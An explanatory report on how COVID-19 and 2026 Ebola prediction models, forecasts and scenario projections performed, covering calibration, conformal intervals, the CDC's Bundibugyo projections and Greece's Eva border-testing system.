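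The 4C Mortality Score performed best. Its developers built it from the records of adults in 260 British hospitals. A doctor adds up points for age, sex, other illnesses, a few bedside measurements and two blood tests. Its average C index was 0.80, which means that when a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the score ranked the patient who died higher in about four pairs out of five. De Jong and colleagues expect a C index between 0.72 and 0.86 in a new setting. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* looked closely at 49 COVID-19 scores and concluded that only this one could be recommended for clinical use so far.

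The absolute risks from the score's online calculator were less reliable. On average, 71 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted, but this ratio varied widely between places, as it did for the other models.

Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, ran a similar test in nine low- and middle-income countries, eight in Africa plus India. Of 144 models, they could test only four. They excluded 35 for a high risk of bias in the choice of patients or predictors, and 11 because the developers had not described them fully. The other 94 needed information, such as blood values or scans, that the hospitals' records mostly lacked. Accuracy figures do not show this problem, but a hospital without the required laboratory test cannot use the model at all.

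Damen and colleagues tested the three mortality models on records of 11,338 patients, 1,063 of whom died. The models ranked these patients by risk fairly well, with average AUCs between 0.76 and 0.84, but their predicted risks were again far off.

| Mortality model | Tested by | Deaths per 100 predicted, on average | Likely range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | de Jong and colleagues | 71 | 21 to 239 |
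| Xie | de Jong and colleagues | 96 | 21 to 428 |
| Wang (clinical) | de Jong and colleagues | 65 | 23 to 189 |
| Wang (clinical) | Damen and colleagues | 132 | 35 to 499 |
| Berzuini | Damen and colleagues | 74 | 10 to 570 |
| Zhang | Damen and colleagues | 436 | 171 to 1,110 |

A hospital adopting the Xie model could see as few as a fifth or as many as four times the deaths the model predicts, although its predictions look almost perfect on average. The Wang model, which uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease, predicted too many deaths in one study and too few in the other. In the 2024 study, the Zhang model had the highest AUC of the three but the worst calibration. A hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have underestimated patients' risk about fourfold.

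Death rates in the groups that de Jong and colleagues studied ranged from 4 per cent in a Brazilian hospital to more than 46 per cent in the Mexican national data. Patients' ages and blood test results explain part of this difference. The rest may come from admission rules, treatment or the number of free beds, none of which the models include. The fourth model that Damen and colleagues tested, which predicts admission to intensive care, overestimated the number of admissions, probably because admission depends on whether a bed is free as well as on how ill the patient is.

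These data are good evidence that a simple tool like the 4C score can rank patients usefully across countries. But they only weakly support rules that depend on a patient's exact risk, such as sending home everyone below 5 per cent, until a hospital has adjusted the score's predictions to its own patients.

### When fewer patients have the disease

The adjustment is easiest when only the share of infected patients has changed. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 80 per cent of infected patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of uninfected ones (its specificity). A hospital uses it on 1,000 patients at the peak of a wave and on another 1,000 three months later.

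| | Peak: 30% infected | Later: 2% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients flagged | 240 of 300 | 16 of 20 |
| Uninfected patients flagged | 70 of 700 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 240 of 310 (77%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Share of cleared patients who are infected | 60 of 690 (9%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

If a hospital isolated the patients flagged by the tool together in one ward, most of them would be infected at the peak. Three months later, the ward would have six uninfected patients for each infected one. But a negative result would be more reliable by then, so the hospital might keep the tool for ruling the disease out.

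Statisticians can correct for such a distribution shift by working with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The odds of infection before the test were 30 to 70 at the peak and are now 2 to 98, which is 21 times lower. Dividing the odds for a flagged patient by 21 gives the new value:

old odds = 240/70 ≈ 3.43

new odds = 3.43/21 ≈ 0.163

new probability = 0.163/1.163 ≈ 14%

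Updating a model's intercept multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same factor. De Jong and colleagues recommend updating the slope too, which corrects predictions that are too extreme. The intensive-care model in the 2024 study had a slope of 0.37 instead of the ideal 1. Leaving the intercept aside, a predicted risk of 90 per cent should have been about 69 per cent, and a predicted risk of 10 per cent should have been about 31 per cent.

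Both corrections require data on local outcomes, which are scarce at the start of an epidemic. If deaths occur independently, a hospital that has recorded 25 deaths can estimate the ratio of actual to predicted deaths to within about 40 per cent. With 100 deaths, the margin is about 20 per cent. Wynants and colleagues note that updating an existing model takes less data than developing a new one, which is a reason to prefer updating to building hundreds of separate models, as researchers did in 2020.

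The calculation with odds is also valid only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Suppose an influenza season starts and the model flags many influenza patients as COVID-19 cases, so that specificity falls to 80 per cent. It now flags 196 uninfected patients instead of 98, and only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct. Correcting for prevalence alone would still give an estimate of 14 per cent.

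### Alarms in hospitals that already had them

Some hospitals already had a prediction model in their electronic record system. Epic, an American company that sells such systems, supplies a deterioration index that scores how likely a patient is to get worse. It was designed before COVID-19, and its formula is proprietary. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Singh et al., 2021) tested the index on 392 patients at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.79, close to that of the 4C score. Of the patients who reached a high threshold, 74 per cent later died or needed intensive care or a ventilator, but only 39 per cent of all the patients who deteriorated had reached it. Clinicians therefore had good reason to watch high-scoring patients closely, but could not rely on a score below the threshold to rule out deterioration.

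Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had more problems. Its alerts prompt staff to examine the patient and consider antibiotics. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent early in the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

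These counts do not show how many of the extra alerts were false. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But whether or not the alerts were correct, already overstretched nurses and doctors had to respond to more of them.

In April 2020, the clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a feverish patient with rapid breathing might well have had a bacterial infection. By April, many such patients had COVID-19, which antibiotics do not treat. Updating the model's intercept could not have separated the two groups, because the model had not been trained on patients with the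 new disease. The hospital could act quickly because the committee had the authority to withdraw the model and doctors could still recognise sepsis without it.

### Keeping a model up to date

In early 2020, clinicians at Northwell Health, New York's largest health system, were using a survival calculator that its researchers had built from the records of more than 5,200 patients. *Machine learning to assist clinical decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Debnath, Barnaby and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average hospital stay then rose fivefold among patients who died and fourfold among those who went home. One reason is that only short stays can end in the first weeks of a wave. Training data from those weeks therefore include hardly any patients who died after a month on a ventilator. Debnath and colleagues expected early models to deteriorate for this reason, though they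 did not measure the decline. They called for frequent automatic retraining and fresh validation.

Retraining a model has a drawback when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 per cent of a group of patients will die without early treatment, doctors treat them early and only 10 per cent die. A monitoring program will report that the model overestimates risk. If engineers retrain it on these outcomes, it will rate similar patients as low-risk, and they may not get the early treatment that saved others.

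*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate after deployment. For example, a tool may predict that a patient will probably die even on a ventilator. The doctors give the ventilator to someone else, the patient dies and the hospital records a correct prediction. Monitoring accuracy cannot reveal whether the patient would have lived with the ventilator. To find out whether the tool does harm, a hospital has to compare similar patients treated with and without its advice, ideally in a randomised trial.

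Methods for judging models have improved since the first COVID-19 reviews. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons and colleagues, 2025) updates the PROBAST checklist for models built with either machine learning or older statistical methods. It separates the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation. That distinction would have helped in 2020, when a good independent test could still have justified some trust in a badly built model.

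### A model for children with Ebola

The same questions apply to the Ebola outbreak of 2026, where there are far fewer patients to learn from. EPiC (Ebola Virus Disease Prognosis in Children) is a machine-learning model that estimates which children are in most danger. It uses age, a laboratory measure related to the amount of virus in the blood, and symptoms such as bleeding, diarrhoea and trouble breathing or swallowing. Its developers built it from the records of 579 children in West Africa and published it in October 2022.

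EPiC's developers also tested it on 74 children from a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it distinguished outcomes about as well as before, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists identify children most at risk from Ebola* (2026). Few of the COVID-19 imaging models had passed a test in another country, let alone another epidemic. But 74 children are too few to establish calibration. If half of them had died, the 95 per cent interval for the death rate alone would run from about 39 to 61 per cent. The developers also used only existing records, so they could not show that using EPiC saves lives.

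Both outbreaks involved the Zaire species of the virus, so neither set of records covers Bundibugyo. Five months after officials declared the 2026 outbreak, Ya Libnan mentioned no test of EPiC on Bundibugyo patients. A different death rate would make the predicted risks inaccurate, as happened with the COVID-19 models. A more specific worry is that a laboratory test that detects Bundibugyo poorly, as some did at the start of the outbreak, could also underestimate the amount of virus, and EPiC would then rate a gravely ill child as low-risk.

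Treatment centres could check this without endangering anyone by calculating EPiC's prediction for each child, withholding it from the staff treating the child, and comparing it with the outcome.

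## Can forecasts carry a guarantee when an epidemic changes course?

The developers of EPiC had few children to test it on, but someone who forecasts weekly hospital admissions can compare each forecast with the true number a week later and use past errors to decide how wide the next prediction interval should be. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, turns this idea into a statistical guarantee.

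### An interval built from past errors

Suppose the forecaster has made 19 weekly forecasts and wants a 95 per cent interval for the next one. She records how far each forecast was from the true number, in either direction, and finds that her largest error was 80 admissions. Her model now predicts 400 admissions, so she publishes an interval of 320 to 480.

The next error will be the twentieth. If the order of the errors carries no information, statisticians call them exchangeable, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones, so the interval has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true number. The forecaster needs no other assumption, and her model doesn't have to be good. A bad model makes larger errors, which produce a wider interval with the same coverage.

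With n past errors and an allowed miss rate α, she sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 19 errors and α = 0.05, k is 19, which selects the largest error. For 99 errors, k is 95, which selects the fifth largest. With 18 errors, k is still 19, but there is no 19th error to select, so no finite interval carries the guarantee. For a new disease, collecting enough errors can take months. A forecaster who started when officials declared the Bundibugyo outbreak on 15 May 2026 would not have had 19 weekly errors until late September, by which time the country had recorded thousands of cases.

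A new wave breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose weekly admissions have hovered around 400 and then rise by half each week, to 600, 900 and 1,350. If the model predicts that each week will resemble the last, its errors are 200, 300 and 450, and all three outcomes fall far outside an interval of plus or minus 80. The order of the errors didn't matter in the quiet months, but now the latest are the largest. Measuring errors in percentages helps only a little. If the worst past error was 20 per cent, a rise of 50 per cent still falls outside the interval. A model that extends the recent growth would do better while admissions were rising, but would overshoot when the wave peaked.

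### Widening the interval after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to do without exchangeability. The forecaster changes α every week, depending on whether the last interval contained the true number:

next α = current α + γ × (0.05 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true number fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how much α changes in response. If γ is 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. A success raises α by 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss. The forecaster keeps her latest 99 errors, and the table shows what happens when a surge begins and her intervals miss the true number several weeks in a row.

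| Misses in a row | α | Error that sets the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | Fifth largest |
| 1 | 0.0405 | Fourth largest |
| 2 | 0.0310 | Third largest |
| 3 | 0.0215 | Second largest |
| 4 | 0.0120 | Largest |
| 5 | 0.0025 | None: the interval has no upper limit |

After the fifth miss, the only interval that satisfies the rule covers every possible number of admissions. This interval cannot miss, but it is useless to a hospital manager. α takes another 15 weeks to rise enough to allow a finite interval.

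The guarantee follows from adding up the weekly changes. Over 104 weeks:

final α = 0.05 + γ × (5.2 − number of misses)

Once α reaches zero, the interval covers every possible value and cannot miss, so α never falls below −γ. The number of misses therefore cannot exceed 5.2 + (0.05 + γ)/γ, which is 11 misses if γ is 0.01. The second term does not grow with time, so over many years the share of misses settles at 5 per cent. The proof assumes nothing about the epidemic, so it holds through new variants, lockdowns and changes in testing.

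The guarantee covers only an average over time. Five per cent of 104 weeks is about five weeks, and all five may fall in the surge. A forecaster who was wrong in those five weeks and right in the other 99 would still have met the guarantee, even though the hospital ran out of beds in the weeks she missed. A larger γ shortens the run of misses but makes the forecasts less useful. If γ is 0.05, a single miss in this example produces an interval with no upper limit.

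### The record of the COVID-19 forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers the best evidence on how forecasts performed in a real pandemic. From April 2020, research groups submitted forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcomes, so hindsight could not influence them. The Hub averaged these forecasts into an ensemble.

Forecasts of deaths did fairly well. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that an ensemble, which combined the forecasts of many models, was more consistently accurate than any one of them. Two thirds of the 27 individual models beat a naive baseline that projected the latest number forward. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, and at 20 weeks they were three to five times as large as at one week.

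Forecasts of cases failed when they would have been most useful. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. Most models beat the baseline. But while cases were rising in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true number less than half the time. The true number therefore fell outside the interval at least ten times as often as the forecasters had stated.

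Deaths are easier to forecast partly because they follow infections by several weeks, so rising case counts give a warning. Forecasters of cases have no equally clear signal. The CDC stopped publishing summaries of the case forecasts because too many outcomes fell outside the intervals, though it continued to collect and analyse the forecasts. This was sensible because a hospital that relied on the intervals in a quiet month would have had no sign that they were about to fail.

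Influenza is also hard to forecast, despite decades of data. The CDC runs FluSight, a live competition to forecast hospital admissions with flu. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. For the ensemble and most of its members, the coverage of 95 per cent intervals was worse for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

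### AI forecasters and hindsight

Language models can use information that a compartmental model can't take as input, such as the text of a new policy. In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model called PandemicLLM to predict the trend in COVID-19 hospital admissions from case counts, policy descriptions and information about new variants. The model sorted the coming trend into categories ranging from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. They report better results than existing models across all 50 American states over 19 months, but the test was retrospective.

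Researchers at Google had a language model write the forecasting software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a program, scores it and then tries to improve on the best versions. Fourteen of the resulting programs beat the Forecast Hub's ensemble on COVID-19 hospital admissions. This comparison was also retrospective.

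Tests on past data tend to make a forecasting model look more accurate than it is. Health departments revise their counts for weeks, so a developer who uses the final figures gives the model better information than anyone had at the time. A language model's training data may also include reports of the wave it is being tested on. A developer who tries thousands of programs on the same season will find some that do well by luck, unless she holds back data for a final test. Live forecasts, such as the one LOVS made before officials declared the Ebola outbreak, avoid all three problems.

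### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an excellent model can fail because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a health minister imposes restrictions whenever the published forecast exceeds 600 hospital admissions a day, and that there will be 800 admissions a day without restrictions and 400 with them. Any forecast above 600 will then lead to 400 admissions, and any other forecast will lead to 800, so no number the forecaster publishes can be correct.

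A gradual response is easier to deal with. If every two admissions in the forecast scare people into preventing one, the true number will be 800 minus half the forecast, and a forecast of 533 will be correct. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react to the forecast to find that number.

The adaptive method's guarantee still holds here, because it holds for any sequence of outcomes. But when a warning succeeds in changing the outcome, the method counts the forecast as an error and widens the next interval. It is better for the forecaster to publish two numbers, 800 without restrictions and 400 with them. These are scenario projections, and only the one whose scenario occurs can be checked against what happens.

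During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, calculated for the CDC that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones. The whole epidemic ended with just over 28,000 reported cases. AP's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026) notes that some of the CDC's modelling from that time proved far off. But a great deal had changed, since foreign governments sent help and local people altered how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The gap between 1.4 million and 28,000 doesn't show how much these changes reduced the number of cases and how much of the estimate was too high to begin with.

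### The Ebola projections of June 2026

The CDC faced the same difficulty when it published projections for the Bundibugyo outbreak on 5 June 2026. Nobody knew how large the outbreak already was. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to estimate how many people had been infected by 27 May.

The first calculation worked backwards from deaths. Officials had reported 240 confirmed and suspected deaths. If 30 per cent of these were due to Ebola, the disease had killed 72 people. About 33 per cent of patients died in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, so 72 deaths imply about 218 cases. But deaths occur on average about 11 days after patients fall ill, and with cases doubling every ten days, the outbreak would have roughly doubled in that time. This gives an estimate of 451 cases.

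The other calculation started from three infected travellers found in Uganda. Given how many people cross the border each day, three exported cases suggested about 945 cases in Ituri province (95 per cent interval 196 to 2,274). At least two of the three had reportedly travelled to get medical care, so an estimate based on ordinary travel may be too high. Across all their assumptions, McCabe and colleagues estimated between about 280 and 2,520 cases, a ninefold difference in the starting point of any projection.

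Because the number of deaths by 24 May was uncertain, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, assumed three different totals: 50, 100 and 200. The official record for that day listed 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths.

Mooring and colleagues used a branching process, which follows individual chains of infection instead of moving people between groups. Each simulated outbreak starts with one person who catches the virus from an animal. That person infects a random number of others, each of whom does the same after a random delay. Some outbreaks die out after a few cases, while others grow rapidly. The researchers kept only those that had their first death by 24 April and reached the assumed number of deaths by 24 May, and continued until they had 500 for each death count.

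In each of the 500, they then isolated 20, 50, 70 or 95 per cent of patients from 24 May. These patients entered isolation an average of two days after their first symptoms and infected nobody after that. The simulations ran until 22 August.

| Assumed deaths by 24 May | Patients isolated | Simulations with 20,000 or more cases | Simulations with 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 65% | 69% |
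| 50 | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 50 | 70% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 20% | 76% | 87% |

The results depend so heavily on isolation because the epidemic switches from growth to decline when somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of patients are isolated. The median basic reproduction number in the simulations with 50 deaths was 2.51. Leaving aside the two-day delay, isolating half of all patients reduces it to about 1.26, so cases continue to grow. Isolating 70 per cent reduces it to about 0.75, so cases fall. Mooring and colleagues included the 95 per cent level to find a lower limit for transmission, not because they thought anyone could achieve it.

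The number of deaths assumed at the starting point matters too. Raising it from 50 to 200 increased the share of simulations that reached 10,000 cases at 70 per cent isolation from 6 to 42 per cent. Each doubling of the assumed deaths made the estimated start of the outbreak ten or eleven days earlier, so underestimating the deaths by half is much like starting isolation ten days late.

Jason Asher, who heads the CDC's forecasting centre, told reporters that "a scenario is not a forecast" (CDC briefing transcript, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). When reporters asked which isolation level matched the real situation, Satish Pillai, who led the CDC's Ebola response, said he could not give a percentage but believed it was at the lower end. His answer made the projections sound more like a forecast, because it suggested that the 20 per cent scenario was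 the likely one.

Outside experts were more cautious about the figures than about the danger. Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University told AP that she wouldn't read too much into the specific numbers because there was so little data. According to WKNO's *CDC report* (2026), the epidemiologist Justin Lessler thought outbreaks of that size were possible but that local efforts could make a difference. Mooring and colleagues also say their model leaves out changes in behaviour, such as avoiding sick people.

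### What the counts show

WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 confirmed deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 22 August, the last day of the projections. These totals include only people who tested positive, whereas the CDC's simulations include everyone infected. That difference could explain at least part of the gap between the official totals and the much larger outbreak in the CDC's 20 per cent scenario.

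Two days earlier, Africa CDC had said that only 30 to 40 per cent of cases were being detected. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026) reported modelling by Congolese and British researchers that suggested a true total of 10,000 to 15,000 cases. Dividing the confirmed case count of 22 August by the detection rate gives a somewhat higher range.

| Basis for the number of cases by 22 August | Cases | Size band in the CDC's projections |
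|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by a test | 5,514 | Under 10,000 |
| Confirmed deaths, if 26 to 40% of patients die | 6,600 to 10,200 | Under 10,000, or just above |
| Africa CDC's modelled total (20 August) | 10,000 to 15,000 | 10,000 to 19,999 |
| Confirmed cases, if 30 to 40% are detected | 13,800 to 18,400 | 10,000 to 19,999 |

The estimate from deaths is a rough check that uses the fatality rates from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. It is probably too low, because it leaves out unrecorded deaths and patients who died later. About 48 per cent of the confirmed patients had died by then, compared with 33 per cent in earlier outbreaks. One likely reason is that many people with mild illness never had a test.

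All of these figures are below 20,000. If only 20 per cent of patients were isolated and 50 people had died by 24 May, the outbreak was smaller than about two thirds of the simulations, which would not be remarkable. One simulation in five ended between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, and another 15 per cent ended below 10,000.

The count has more than doubled since, to 12,484 confirmed cases on 1 December, according to WAM's *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000* (2026). The CDC's figures stopped in August, so this count cannot test them. The increase averages about 480 confirmed cases a week, so the outbreak has grown steadily rather than exponentially. If health workers still detected only 30 to 40 per cent of cases, the true total would be between 31,000 and 42,000, but that detection rate is an estimate for August and may have changed. Detection was still poor in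 at least one respect in November, when only 15 per cent of new cases were among known contacts, according to Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*.

### Why nobody can yet score the projections

The CDC's 65 per cent figure applies only if 20 per cent of patients were isolated, and nobody measured how many were. If the true total on 22 August was 14,000, for example, it could be that 20 per cent were isolated and the model overestimated how fast the virus spreads, or that 45 per cent were isolated and the model was accurate.

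Other evidence narrows the range but does not settle the question. Health workers can isolate only the patients they find, so if they detected at most 40 per cent of cases, they isolated at most 40 per cent. They found many patients too late to isolate them. Of the 302 confirmed deaths WHO recorded in the week to 23 August, 171 occurred at home or in ordinary clinics rather than in an Ebola treatment facility.

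Yet isolation at that level cannot explain why growth had slowed. Gale, Ambaye and Kew report in *Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* that Africa CDC put the effective reproduction number at a little over 1 in late August. Isolating 40 per cent of patients would only reduce the model's 2.51 to about 1.5. Either the virus was less contagious than the CDC assumed, or something else was slowing its spread, such as safer burials or people keeping their distance from the sick. In the second case, the projections may have helped cause the slowdown, but the counts cannot show whether they did.

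To test the CDC's model fairly, researchers would first estimate how many people had been infected, for example from antibodies in blood samples collected after the outbreak. They would then work out what share of those people had entered isolation, and how soon. Finally, they would rerun the model with these values, leaving everything else as it was in June, and compare the result with the true total. Even then, one outbreak could hardly refute a probability of 65 per cent, though it could cast serious doubt on a probability of 1 per cent. The model would have been badly wrong if it turned out that 70 per cent of patients had been isolated, only 50 people had died by 24 May and more than 20,000 had caught the virus.

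In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) checked how long each scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality. They lasted 22 weeks on average, after which an unexpected variant usually made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, the coverage of the combined projections was near its target. This suggests that models can be well calibrated several months ahead if their assumptions hold, but it gives no protection against a variant that nobody included in the scenarios.

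The CDC has sometimes tried to identify the right scenario during an outbreak. In October 2025 it judged, from several indicators and expert opinion, that a smaller Ebola outbreak in the country's Kasai province was following its "Scenario A" (CDC, *Scenario assessment*, 2025). This is useful for planning, but if the case count is one of the indicators, a match between the scenario and the count is not evidence that the model works.

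### A projection that did fail

Some projections assume only that the curve of cases will keep its shape, and the counts themselves can refute those. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, fitted several curves to the confirmed Ebola cases reported up to 14 July, when there were 2,073. The best fit by standard statistical criteria was a Gompertz curve, which rises quickly and then levels off:

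cases by day t = K × exp(−b × exp(−r × t))

K is the number at which the curve levels off, r sets how quickly growth slows and b shifts the curve in time. The fitted K was about 3,512. For 14 January 2027, six months ahead, the curve gave 3,508 cases, with a 95 per cent range of 3,049 to 4,110.

The outbreak passed the curve's final level within 16 days. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 3,605 confirmed cases on 30 July, and by 23 August there were 5,584, far above the upper limit for January. A simpler projection, which added 47.6 cases a day, forecast 10,839 for January. The outbreak took longer to exceed that figure, but the total was above 11,000 by mid-November, according to the joint statement carried by allAfrica.

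Mwenebitu and colleagues had tested the Gompertz curve by fitting it to shorter stretches of the data and predicting the total on 14 July. All four predictions were too low, by between 5.6 and 27 per cent. The team therefore called its projections highly uncertain planning scenarios and warned against treating them as upper limits.

The range was narrow because of how they calculated it. They took the gaps between the fitted curve and the reported counts, shuffled them at random, added them back to the curve and fitted a new curve to the result, repeating this 2,000 times. Shuffling assumes that the order of the gaps carries no information, much as conformal prediction does. The range therefore reflected how precisely the data determined a Gompertz curve, but not the possibility that the epidemic would stop following one.

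It stopped partly because the national total combines many local epidemics. Between late July and late August, three-week case counts fell from 223 to 50 in Mongbwalu, one of the early centres, and rose from 9 to 47 in Wamba, in another province. A curve fitted while the early centres are slowing down will level off too soon if the virus then takes hold elsewhere. The July data were also consistent with a much larger outbreak. When Mwenebitu and colleagues removed a limit on one parameter of a more flexible curve, it fitted the same counts with about half the error and levelled off above 24,000 cases.

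## What happened when algorithms decided whom to test, isolate or vaccinate?

During COVID-19, some governments and hospitals used algorithms to choose which people to test, isolate or vaccinate. Unlike forecasts and projections, which describe whole populations, these algorithms were applied to individuals, so an error could mean that someone stayed home for ten days unnecessarily or waited longer for protection.

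| System | What went in | What followed for the person | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Greece, 2020 | Traveller's origin, age and sex; recent test results | A swab, and isolation until the result came | Border agents, who could test other travellers |
| NHS COVID-19 app, England and Wales, from 2020 | Bluetooth signals between phones; positive tests | Advice to isolate, later often to take a test | The user, who could ignore it |
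| QCovid, England, 2021 | Health records, age, ethnicity, weight, postcode | Advice to stay at home; for many, an earlier vaccine | The patient's doctor |
| Stanford's vaccine formula, 2020 | Age and job | A place in the queue | Hospital managers |
| Phone-location tracing, Israel, from 2020 | Location data held by the security service | An order to isolate | Health officials, on appeal |
| Health codes, China, 2020–22 | Travel, contacts, test results, declared symptoms | Free movement or quarantine | Local officials |

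### Eva at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with enough tests for about one arriving household in six. From 6 August to 1 November, a reinforcement learning system called Eva allocated the tests at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built and ran Eva with the Greek government. Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva then chose whom to test, and those travellers isolated for 24 to 48 hours while a laboratory processed their samples. Travellers who tested positive went into quarantine.

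Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, which made it hard to tell risky countries from safe ones. If 100 travellers from a small country have had a test, most likely none was positive, and a single positive result would suggest a prevalence five times the average. Eva therefore blended each country's own results with the average for similar countries:

estimate = (S × average + positives) / (S + tests)

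The average carries the same weight as S tests, and Eva recalculated both S and the average from recent data. If S is 300 and the average is 0.2 per cent, a country with 1 positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2 per cent but an estimated rate of 0.46 per cent. A country with 60 positives in 3,000 tests has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 1.84 per cent because the larger number of tests gives the raw rate more weight.

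If Eva had tested only the travellers with the highest estimates, within days it would have had no information about countries with a moderate risk, because it discarded old results. Nobody would have noticed an outbreak in one of those countries. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who has to try several slot machines to learn which one pays best. Eva gave each group of travellers an index somewhat above its estimated prevalence, by a larger margin when the estimate was less certain. The next test went to the group with the highest index, as long as the port had tests left.

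Results took two days, so an uncertain group would have kept its high index all day and received thousands of tests. To prevent this, Eva entered the expected result after allocating each test. For a group with an estimated prevalence of 0.2 per cent, it added 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the group's index fell and the next test could go to another group.

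About 40 per cent of the tests were used for learning, and went to travellers who would have been skipped if only the groups with the highest estimated prevalence had been tested. The designers aimed for at least 500 tests per group every two weeks, which they thought would distinguish a prevalence of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. That seems optimistic, because 500 tests have an 8 per cent chance of finding nobody infected at 0.5 per cent, and a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one infected person at 0.1 per cent.

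### How much did targeting gain?

Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate how many infections it would have found. They reweighted the infections Eva found by how likely random testing was to reach the same kind of traveller. An invented example with two countries shows the calculation.

| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
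| Eva's tests | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 |
| Infections Eva found | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Random tests | 1,700 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Infections random tests would find | 30 × 1,700/3,000 = 17 | 1 × 1,700/400 ≈ 4 | 21 |

Eva finds about 1.5 times as many infections here. The method works even if Eva's prevalence estimates are wrong, because Eva picked travellers at random within each group. It needs some tests in every group, so the tests Eva used for learning also made the evaluation possible. Bastani and colleagues left out travellers whom border agents tested on their own initiative, who were only 0.6 per cent of arrivals.

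In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, with a range of about 1.6 to 2.2 at one standard deviation either way. In October, when there were fewer travellers per test, the ratio fell to 1.36.

In the peak season, Eva also detected 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as testing in proportion to each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Models trained on these published figures did hardly better than chance at identifying countries where more than 0.5 per cent of arrivals were infected, and case counts typically lagged nine days behind infections among arrivals. By October, Eva detected only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many infections as these simpler policies, a difference too small to distinguish from none.

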